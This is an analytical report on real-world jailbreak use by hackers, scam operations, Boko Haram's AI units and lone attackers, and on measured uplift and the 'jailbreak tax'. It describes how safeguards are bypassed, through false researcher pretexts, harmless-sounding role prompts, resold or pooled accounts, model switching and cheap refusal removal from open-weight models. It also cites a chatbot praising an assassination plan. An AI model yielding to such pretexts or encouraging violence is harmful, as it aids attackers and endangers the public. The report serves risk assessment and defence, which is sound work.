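Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) also reported that the Chinese hacking group APT31 claimed to be a security researcher testing a tool. Another China-based group used Gemini several days a week for coding and research, but Gemini refused its requests to build things that broke Google's rules. Google also found malware that prompts Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. The malware needed no jailbreak because its requests look ordinary and probably wouldn't seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where they came from.

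The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes a rare example of a jailbreak that criminals distributed as part of a product. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, uses Gemini to work out how to operate the victim's phone. Its instructions give Gemini a harmless-sounding role, which Google says is meant to get past the safety filters. Every infected phone sends the same instructions, so the criminals need only one jailbreak for all their victims, but Google also has a fixed pattern to look for. Google says it has disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware.

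Google wrote in the same report that threat actors had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". The passage is about attacks on AI systems, so Google may not have been assessing jailbreaks. But the remark is consistent with the cases, none of which involves a sophisticated jailbreak.

Google's latest reports focus more on automation. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the September edition, which found that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described threat actors moving beyond basic prompting to teams of autonomous AI agents. These groups are automating their hacking, which is different from automating the search for jailbreaks.

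Google's cases involve more false pretexts than Anthropic's, perhaps because the hackers Google describes often asked directly for help with an attack. Many of the people in Anthropic's report wanted software, translation or political articles, which a chatbot has less reason to refuse.

### An outside check from the attackers' own machines

Both companies were describing misuse of their own products. Biasini's logs came from several developers' tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and they support the same conclusion. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. His team found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

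When a model did refuse, it often made little difference. One user switched to an uncensored model, which did the job. Another was building a tool to knock websites offline and already had a working version by the time the model refused.

Biasini concludes that skill mattered more than safeguards. Novices could produce working but limited malware that they couldn't improve, while skilled users got far more out of the same models. If he is right, safeguards were hardly slowing either group, so cheaper jailbreaks would help them little, and novices would still lack the knowledge to make much use of the answers.

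This probably describes the defences of the past year or so better than those of the newest models. It also concerns coding tools, where a claim of permission is hard to dismiss because professional testers do have permission to attack the systems they work on. The same claim is unlikely to get a chatbot to answer a question about nerve agents.

### The resale market

Someone who doesn't want to look for a jailbreak can buy one. Google found several tools for sale on English- and Russian-language criminal forums in 2025, and nearly all the notable ones offered help with phishing. Many are priced like ordinary software, with a free version that shows advertisements and a subscription for extras such as image generation.

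The best-documented of these services is Xanthorox. Its sellers advertised it as a custom AI, running on their own computers, that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial models, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google describes the commercial models as jailbroken. It hasn't published Xanthorox's price or number of customers, so there is little basis for judging how much people used it. Google says it shut down all the accounts and projects it could link to the service.

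A market for services like Xanthorox might exist even though jailbreaks are easy to copy, because a subscriber also gets accounts, a convenient interface and someone who will find another jailbreak when the old one stops working. The seller has a strong incentive to lie about the product, because customers who knew it was Gemini might go to Gemini directly.

Most of the resale Anthropic describes is of plain access to Claude, without a jailbreak. The evidence of real use is much stronger for this kind of resale. One relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The fake dating apps and several Chinese AI companies also bought access from resellers. One of these companies, Moonshot, used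 a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Suppliers have automated much of this business. Google found a Chinese hacking group trying to use a public script that is supposed to open premium chatbot accounts, pass the checks meant to stop bots, and immediately cancel the subscription. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker with many accounts loses little when one is banned. This supports Gleave's view that account bans are a weak defence, although a ban can still interrupt a project or expose the people behind it.

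Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model, and its software stole customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Moonshot did the reverse, passing almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days without telling them. A forum user's claim to be using a particular jailbroken model is therefore poor evidence even of which model they are using.

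The virologists' platform comes closest to selling what a jailbreak provides. Its customers wanted an answer and didn't have to care which model gave it. A reseller can offer this without finding a jailbreak, as long as some capable model will answer.

### Whether criminals run automated searches

There is no good public evidence that criminals run automated searches for jailbreaks. Together, Anthropic, Google and Cisco Talos describe dozens of operations in which people used excuses, rewording, public prompts, split tasks, stolen keys and bought accounts. None of them had software that generated and tested jailbreaks to get help with a crime.

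The closest example came from an AI company. Anthropic caught an unnamed lab sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its private reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. This had the same structure as FAR.AI's test, but the aim was to train a competing model. At an illustrative 2 cents a request, the search would have cost about $240.

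Other large prompt counts in these reports aren't evidence of automated searches for jailbreaks. Google counted over 100,000 prompts in a campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning, but the attack it describes used one instruction on a wide range of questions. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked.

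The better-organised criminal and espionage groups have the skills to automate a search for jailbreaks, so a lack of ability can't be the reason that nobody has reported them doing it. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security software could detect its malware. If it could, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until it went undetected. An automated search for a jailbreak would work the same way, with a chatbot's safeguards in place of the security software.

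Criminals haven't been publicly reported using automated searches for jailbreaks, probably because they haven't needed them. An attacker who can get help by claiming to be a student doesn't need a program that tests a thousand candidate prompts, even at $58. Some criminals may already run these searches without being caught, or developers may have seen them and kept quiet. Sellers of jailbreaks may also use them unnoticed, since their customers see only the finished product.

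Sellers have the most to gain from automation because they must keep replacing the jailbreaks that developers block. If simple excuses stop working on the most capable models, sellers and well-funded state groups would probably be the first to use automated search. The examples of the virologists' platform and Zhipu suggest that many others would switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

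## Who uses jailbreaks: terrorist groups and lone attackers

Developers' reports mostly cover hackers, scammers and propagandists. The public evidence on terrorists comes mainly from interviews with former fighters, criminal investigations and tests of how chatbots respond to terrorist requests. It suggests that at least one organised group used jailbreaks, which its members learned from other jihadists. There is little sign that lone attackers have needed jailbreaks.

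### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of a terrorist group using chatbots is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a report that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published on July 10, 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria. The former members came from its two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State (ISIS). ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

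The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both factions had set up special units that put questions to chatbots and turned the answers into advice for commanders. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Most ordinary fighters couldn't use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions up the chain of command. Each unit had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

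Much of the expertise came from outside Nigeria. ISIS operatives began training ISWAP members in about 2023, in person and online. They provided encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught members to write prompts and get past restrictions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. JAS members said different jihadist contacts had trained them.

Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates, because ISIS shares technical skills across its branches. This is a reasonable guess, but her interviews cover only Boko Haram.

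### Which requests needed a jailbreak

Many of the group's questions were about everyday problems such as vehicle repair and logistics, which a chatbot would answer for anyone. Others were about military equipment or what had gone wrong in an attack. A chatbot might answer some of these too if nothing in them suggested that a terrorist was asking.

The former members also said chatbots refused requests about subjects including weapons, explosives and attack planning. ADF Magazine reports that they called the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive". Trained users would give a false reason for asking. If that didn't work, they could ask the foreign trainers for help, try a different chatbot, or open a new account if the developer had blocked theirs.

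The false reasons were jailbreaks when they overcame a refusal, but switching accounts or chatbots was not a jailbreak. So Juelich's findings support premise 3, but they don't establish how much of the help the group got from chatbots came from jailbreaks. Working that out would require a record of what members asked and which requests the chatbots refused.

The false reasons were similar to those Google and Cisco Talos found hackers using. The main difference is that Boko Haram had people who taught them to others. A fighter who would have given up after a refusal could pass the question to someone who had learned what to try next.

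### How reliable the testimony is

Published accounts disagree about when Juelich conducted the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Ndagi, a journalist at the Nigerian newspaper Leadership relaying a New York Times report, says they took place over the past year.

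ASIS International says the group used the chatbots mostly in 2024, which fits ADF Magazine's statement that the interviewees were last involved with the groups that year. However, some interviewees described training sessions as late as 2025. Most of the evidence therefore concerns models about two years old when the report came out, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods work on newer ones.

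The interviewees also described events from memory, without chat logs to check their accounts against. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate what it could do or play down their own part in it. Because the factions restricted access to chatbots, some interviewees may have been repeating what others told them. All had left their groups, so they can't say what the units do now.

Developers or intelligence agencies could, in principle, check parts of their story. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies may have seen suspicious users, agencies may hold classified reports and researchers have interviews, but nobody has a safe way to combine this evidence. Developers might also have trouble finding the group's chatbot accounts. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that, according to former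 members, the laptops they got from foreign operatives came with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

There are also good reasons to take the testimony seriously. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which she says helped her gain people's trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). She spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to go back over details. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts.

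Some of the stories are also unflattering. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy a stunt from a film, and that eighteen fighters died in training before eight managed the stunt. Someone who wanted to make the group's use of AI sound impressive would probably have left out the deaths.

The broad claims, that both factions had AI units and that trained members got around some refusals, are therefore fairly credible. The interviews are much weaker evidence about which chatbot gave a particular answer or whether the answer was correct.

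### How the developers responded

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity and designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. When it detects misuse, it can disable the account, block related accounts and work with the police. Anthropic said its safeguards are built to refuse requests tied to violence, attack planning and explosives, and that it also has teams looking for dangerous users. Neither company said in the quoted replies whether it had found Boko Haram accounts.

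AI companies also told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. ASIS International calls this debatable, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. But a company can weaken its promises while improving its filters, so that finding is weak evidence of whether jailbreaks have become harder. In GAO's covert tests, which are more relevant, the safeguards of all four chatbots still failed in the spring of 2026.

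Even if the companies are right about their own models, the group had six chatbots to choose from. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one."

### A test of how chatbots answer terrorist requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a test of how readily AI models comply with requests for help. Its director describes the test's design in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article in a counterterrorism journal. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, repeated several of the figures in a note that month.

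Hadley's team listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. They graded almost 2,500 answers, roughly 90 per model. If they divided the requests evenly, each model gave only three or four answers for each kind of misuse, so the overall results are more reliable than those for one model on one kind of misuse.

Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up. The team wrote three versions of each request, one stating a harmful purpose, one giving no particular purpose and one claiming to come from a researcher. The models complied with 17% of the openly malicious requests and 42% of those presented as research, although the technical content was the same.

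A false claim to be a researcher is the same kind of pretext that hackers and Boko Haram used, though Hadley says the test involved no jailbreaks. If every request that worked with a malicious purpose also worked as research, the research claim succeeded on about 30% of the requests that had failed (25 ÷ 83). Making the claim took no skill or searching. Developers may have intended some of the increase in successful requests, though, since they want to help real researchers.

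The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the content anyway, so a test that only checks for refusal wording would have counted these as safe. Refusal rates varied widely by subject. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about how to avoid detection (operational security).

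To measure uplift, the team had software run web searches and compared each answer with what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave instructions that the graders considered accurate and usable. Each model gave about 90 answers, though, and one such answer was enough to count it in either group.

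Hadley describes all his figures as lower bounds, because a real user can rephrase a question and try again. That is true for someone who keeps trying with the same models, but the averages don't describe the best-known commercial chatbots, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Two of those had their safeguards deliberately removed and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If all the models received the same number of requests, leaving out these two would raise the full refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best.

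### Lone attackers

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks public cases in which AI helped someone with the practical side of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had found more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't show that AI caused the deaths or that the attackers used jailbreaks. The count may leave out many cases because, as Hadley notes, arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the event and only some cases lead to a charge.

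The number of known cases seems to be rising. Research by Broekaert and Webber, summarised in Small Wars Journal, found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Some increase was likely anyway, because more people were using chatbots. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that an attacker depended on it, just as using a search engine wouldn't.

In the earliest well-known case, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the plan with a chatbot. In the chat record quoted by the news site United with Israel, he said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the queen, and the chatbot called this "very wise". It later told him that he could succeed. These exchanges include no refusal, so he had no safeguard to get past. The chatbot gave him approval rather than technical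 help, so a study limited to dangerous instructions would miss this kind of harm.

According to Nair, writing for the website LADbible, this was still the only known case, as of 2025, of a chatbot joining in a conversation about planning an attack. That year Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, said the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". The count depends heavily on what qualifies, since other attackers had by then used chatbots in less direct ways.

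Investigators found that the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives, as International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports. Models often refuse questions about explosives, but they may answer the more ordinary ones. The finding alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT ever refused him, so it isn't good evidence that he used a jailbreak.

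A 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala in May 2025, according to DW. A chatbot can polish a political or personal statement without being told the writer's plans, so he may not have met a refusal.

The evidence of jailbreaking is weaker still for a fire in California in January 2025 that killed 12 people. A study quoted by United with Israel says the man accused of starting it used ChatGPT to plan the arson. This is an allegation, and even if true, it would not by itself show that he bypassed a safeguard.

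None of these cases provides clear evidence of a jailbreak. Some of these attackers may have got what they wanted just by asking, and tests suggest this is often possible. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published research in which eight out of ten chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers plan attacks.

But the known cases are a biased sample. People who gave up after a chatbot refused their requests are unlikely to appear in any list of attacks, and they are the people a cheap jailbreak might help. Steph Guerra, a researcher at the think tank RAND quoted by ADF Magazine, argues in a report on biological threats that cutting off access to information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources or little expertise. If she is right, the price of a jailbreak could matter more for lone attackers than these cases suggest.

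### Persistence, shared know-how and switching

Boko Haram's success with chatbots seems to have come from persistence, training and having several models to choose from. Published accounts of Juelich's interviews describe people coaching one another and trying again after a refusal, but do not mention software that searches for jailbreaks.

Switching between chatbots can be very effective even if each one refuses most requests. In Hadley's test, a false pretext worked on average 42% of the time on any one model. At that rate, someone who tried three models would get at least one answer 80% of the time (1 − 0.58^3) if the models' refusals were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because models tend to refuse the same requests and Hadley's average comes mostly from open-weight models. Even so, the estimate suggests why a group with six chatbots would find refusals manageable.

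Terrorist groups may have little reason to automate the search for jailbreaks. They can already train many members to use the same jailbreak, so automation would save them little work unless developers kept blocking their methods. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that terrorist groups tend to prefer dependable, low-tech methods and that extensive experimentation exposes them to infiltration by intelligence services. An automated search carries a similar risk. But ISWAP was willing to accept technical help from abroad, so its members wouldn't have to run the search themselves. If an ISIS specialist found a jailbreak with automated software, the existing trainers could pass it on as they would a handwritten one.

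Hadley thinks open-weight models are close to ideal for terrorists once their safeguards are removed. He cites researchers who cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% with a single graphics card and less than $200. The largest models are harder to use this way because they need far more than a home computer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable.

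The former members instead described paying for ordinary commercial services, which were probably easier to use and, in 2024, gave the group enough of what it wanted. If those services stop being enough, a lone attacker may struggle to run a large open-weight model, while a group with dedicated staff and foreign technical support would have a much better chance of running one.

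## Whether a jailbroken answer adds to what an attacker could already do

Premise 4 is that a chatbot's answers give attackers help they couldn't otherwise get. A jailbreak can succeed and still make no difference, because the answer may be wrong or available elsewhere. In trials, AI help has had a large effect on hacking and a small, uncertain one on laboratory biology. But much of the help that misusers want doesn't require a jailbreak.

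### Uplift compared with what?

How much a jailbroken chatbot helps an attacker depends on what he would use instead. Suppose a jailbroken chatbot gives an amateur hacker a 40% chance (an invented figure) of breaking into a company's network within a month.

| What he would use instead | Chance of success | Uplift from the jailbroken chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10% | 30 points |
| An open-weight model with its refusals removed | 35% | 5 points |
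| A paid uncensored service that runs on the same chatbot | 40% | none |
| A hired expert | 60% | minus 20 points |

A developer who compares the jailbroken chatbot with a search engine will conclude that the jailbreak quadruples the danger, while one who compares it with an open-weight model will find little change. The most useful comparison is with the best alternative the attacker would actually use. Few novices can hire a criminal expert, who would charge money and might report them. A paid service is a misleading comparison because it may itself depend on a jailbreak that someone else found.

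Time matters as well as the chance of success. The chatbots in GAO's covert tests supplied no new information but saved weeks or months of work. The time saved is a convenience for a patient attacker, but it might allow someone who would have given up after a few days to finish.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had also taken. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them.

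The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. (Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model.) Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so most of this uplift didn't depend on a jailbreak.

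A model's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how much it helps people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them.

### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

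A jailbroken model may give a worse answer than the same model would without safeguards. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure with real harmful requests, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct and nobody should test them. Timm and colleagues, for example, counted detailed answers without checking their accuracy.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the tax by making models refuse harmless questions. They took biology questions and maths problems with known answers, and instructed or trained three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to sound sinister, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then tried eight jailbreaks and marked the answers, leaving out any refusals:

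jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the tax is 25%.

Jailbreaking reduced the models' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The middle-sized Llama model normally solved about 94% of a set of school maths problems, but under one jailbreak it solved only about 8% of those it answered. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest reduction was 26%. Two jailbreaks could get past refusals equally often but produce answers of very different quality, so a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model would lose. Larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

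Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, came to a different conclusion about size. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score.

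Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question, and weaker models often failed to work out what it was. Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding set) than on those that mostly tested recall (12.0%).

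The two studies probably conflict less than they seem. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one older model, and even the largest may have been too weak to show the improvement. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy over all the questions, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. That would make the accuracy losses look larger, so it can't explain why the strongest model lost so little.

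The average jailbreak tax matters less than the tax on jailbreaks that get past current safeguards, which most of the 28 don't. The main exception was the automated attack that UK AISI reported in February 2026. Across three protected models, Anthropic's classifiers missed 92% to 100% of its attempts on 25 harmful biology requests, and it lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The jailbreaks closest to it lowered accuracy by between a tenth and a third. Refining the attack to evade the classifiers better did not make the answers worse. Automated search can therefore produce jailbreaks that reduce accuracy very little, although experts took months to build this tool.

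Jailbreaking might reduce a model's performance more than these figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues could pick the best of ten scores because they knew the right answers, which an attacker wouldn't know. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that accuracy on harmless questions predicts accuracy on harmful ones.

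Small losses in accuracy can also add up over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row and the model normally gets 90% right. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of getting all ten right is 35%. If jailbreaking makes the model give 7.7% fewer correct answers, that chance falls to 16%. With 2% fewer, it falls to 28%. An expert who notices mistakes would lose much less than a novice who trusts every answer.

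### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. This was close to giving them a free jailbreak that doesn't make the answers worse.

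The tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

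Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, versus 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

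The trial gives little evidence about obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, because the researchers supplied both. They also warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst risk from the best models. One of the few similar experiments, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a small pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

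### Whether newer models would help novices more

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial's records and found that the models had given bad advice. Many people had attributed the trial's result only to novices lacking the practical skill to use what a model tells them. But one task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory, and that choice is a computational problem that doesn't depend on manual skill.

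The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was perhaps 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

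Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks.

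Late-2026 models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. When given a one-sentence hint, the models often turned out to have the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, so these models may help experts more.

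The uplift for novices is therefore probably larger now than in 2025, but measuring the change would take another trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate this with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The risk would rise less than novices' success, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid arrest.

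### Hacking

AI makes a much clearer difference to hacking, where an attacker can do all the work on a computer and quickly find out whether an answer is right. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Automation* using penetration testing, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

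| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by the severity of the weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the best score came from someone without it. The AI agent working alone scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never got into the internal network. Combining a person and a model was therefore especially useful for getting deeper into the network.

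All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, so they were not complete beginners. Of the 20 AI users, 15 also attacked machines that were off limits, compared with 2 of the 20 other participants. A criminal wouldn't care about the rules, but careless attacks might make him easier to detect.

Nobody in this trial needed a jailbreak. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it seldom refused during authorised testing. The trial therefore supports the claim that hackers can do substantially more with AI than without it. It doesn't measure how much a jailbroken Claude or GPT model would add for a hacker who already has DeepSeek, and premise 4 depends on that difference.

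### Fake news and scam messages

The jailbreak tax matters less for propaganda, because writing it doesn't require a chatbot to get a long series of technical steps right. But safeguards against propaganda are also weaker, so a jailbreak adds less.

In *JailNewsBench*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) asked nine models from 2025 or earlier to turn real news articles into fake ones, in 22 languages. In some requests they only asked for invented details, while in others they openly called the result fake news. They also tried five simple jailbreaks. The table shows how often the models complied.

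| Models | Asked to add invented details | Openly asked for fake news | Jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 | 47–51% | 10–13% | 75–78% |
| Six open-weight models | 61–69% | 14–20% | 78–86% |

Without a jailbreak, the hosted models would write about half of the articles a propagandist requested if he avoided the words "fake news". If they refused one article, he could request a different one. Jailbreaks would get him more articles, but not clearly more harmful ones. AI judges rated each article's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the three hosted models averaged 2.7 to 3.1 without a jailbreak and 2.6 to 3.3 with one. Jailbroken open-weight models scored slightly lower, at 2.2 to 2.5.

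These scores don't show whether readers would believe the articles. The judges rated features such as professional style and the possible reach of a false claim. Their rankings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers (a correlation of 0.68). The reviewers also ranked the articles by harmfulness, not by whether the articles had persuaded them.

For propaganda, distribution is probably a tighter limit than writing. The Turkish company that used Claude for its Malaysian election platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X. If each could safely post five times a day, the company could use 5,000 posts a day. A chatbot can write that many, so a jailbreak that doubled the output wouldn't help without more accounts. Better posts might spread further, but the company would first have to get people to see them.

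Scams that depend on long conversations are different, because someone has to write to every victim. The fake dating apps that Anthropic found sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 6,720 in that time, so the operators would have needed about 350 people to do the same work. This saving in labor didn't depend on a jailbreak.

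Premise 4 is therefore weak for most harmful text. AI can greatly help propagandists and scammers, but they can usually get that help by asking for something that looks harmless.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

If an open-weight model can do nearly everything a hosted one can, jailbreaking the hosted one adds little to what an attacker could already do. The gap between the two seems fairly small in hacking, where UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be different in biology.

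The jailbreak tax can cancel out a lead of this size. Suppose an open-weight model completes 40% of the tasks an attacker cares about and a better hosted model completes 50%. With a 7.7% tax, the jailbroken hosted model completes about 46%, so it is still worth using. With a 33.1% tax, it completes about 33%, and the attacker would do better with the open-weight model.

Removing an open-weight model's refusals can also make it less capable, but the loss may be small. Nikolić and colleagues added refusals to two Llama models and then retrained the models to remove them, and accuracy hardly changed. Refusals that a developer trained in more thoroughly might be harder to remove without making the model less capable.

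Cost is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte. Holding them in memory would take at least 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. At an illustrative $2 per card per hour, that is $36 an hour, or $1,440 for a 40-hour week. Someone with a few questions would spend less on a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for hacking, which costs an estimated $206. A group that shares the hardware or uses it heavily might find Kimi K3 cheaper.

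Smaller models are much easier to run. Kaneko and colleagues needed only four such cards for their six open-weight models, the largest of which had about 70 billion parameters. At the same price, four cards would cost $8 an hour. These models would be poor substitutes when the task is difficult hacking, but they wrote fake news readily. An attacker can also pay a company to run an open-weight model. He may not be able to remove its refusals, but Yu and colleagues' experience with DeepSeek suggests that he might not need to.

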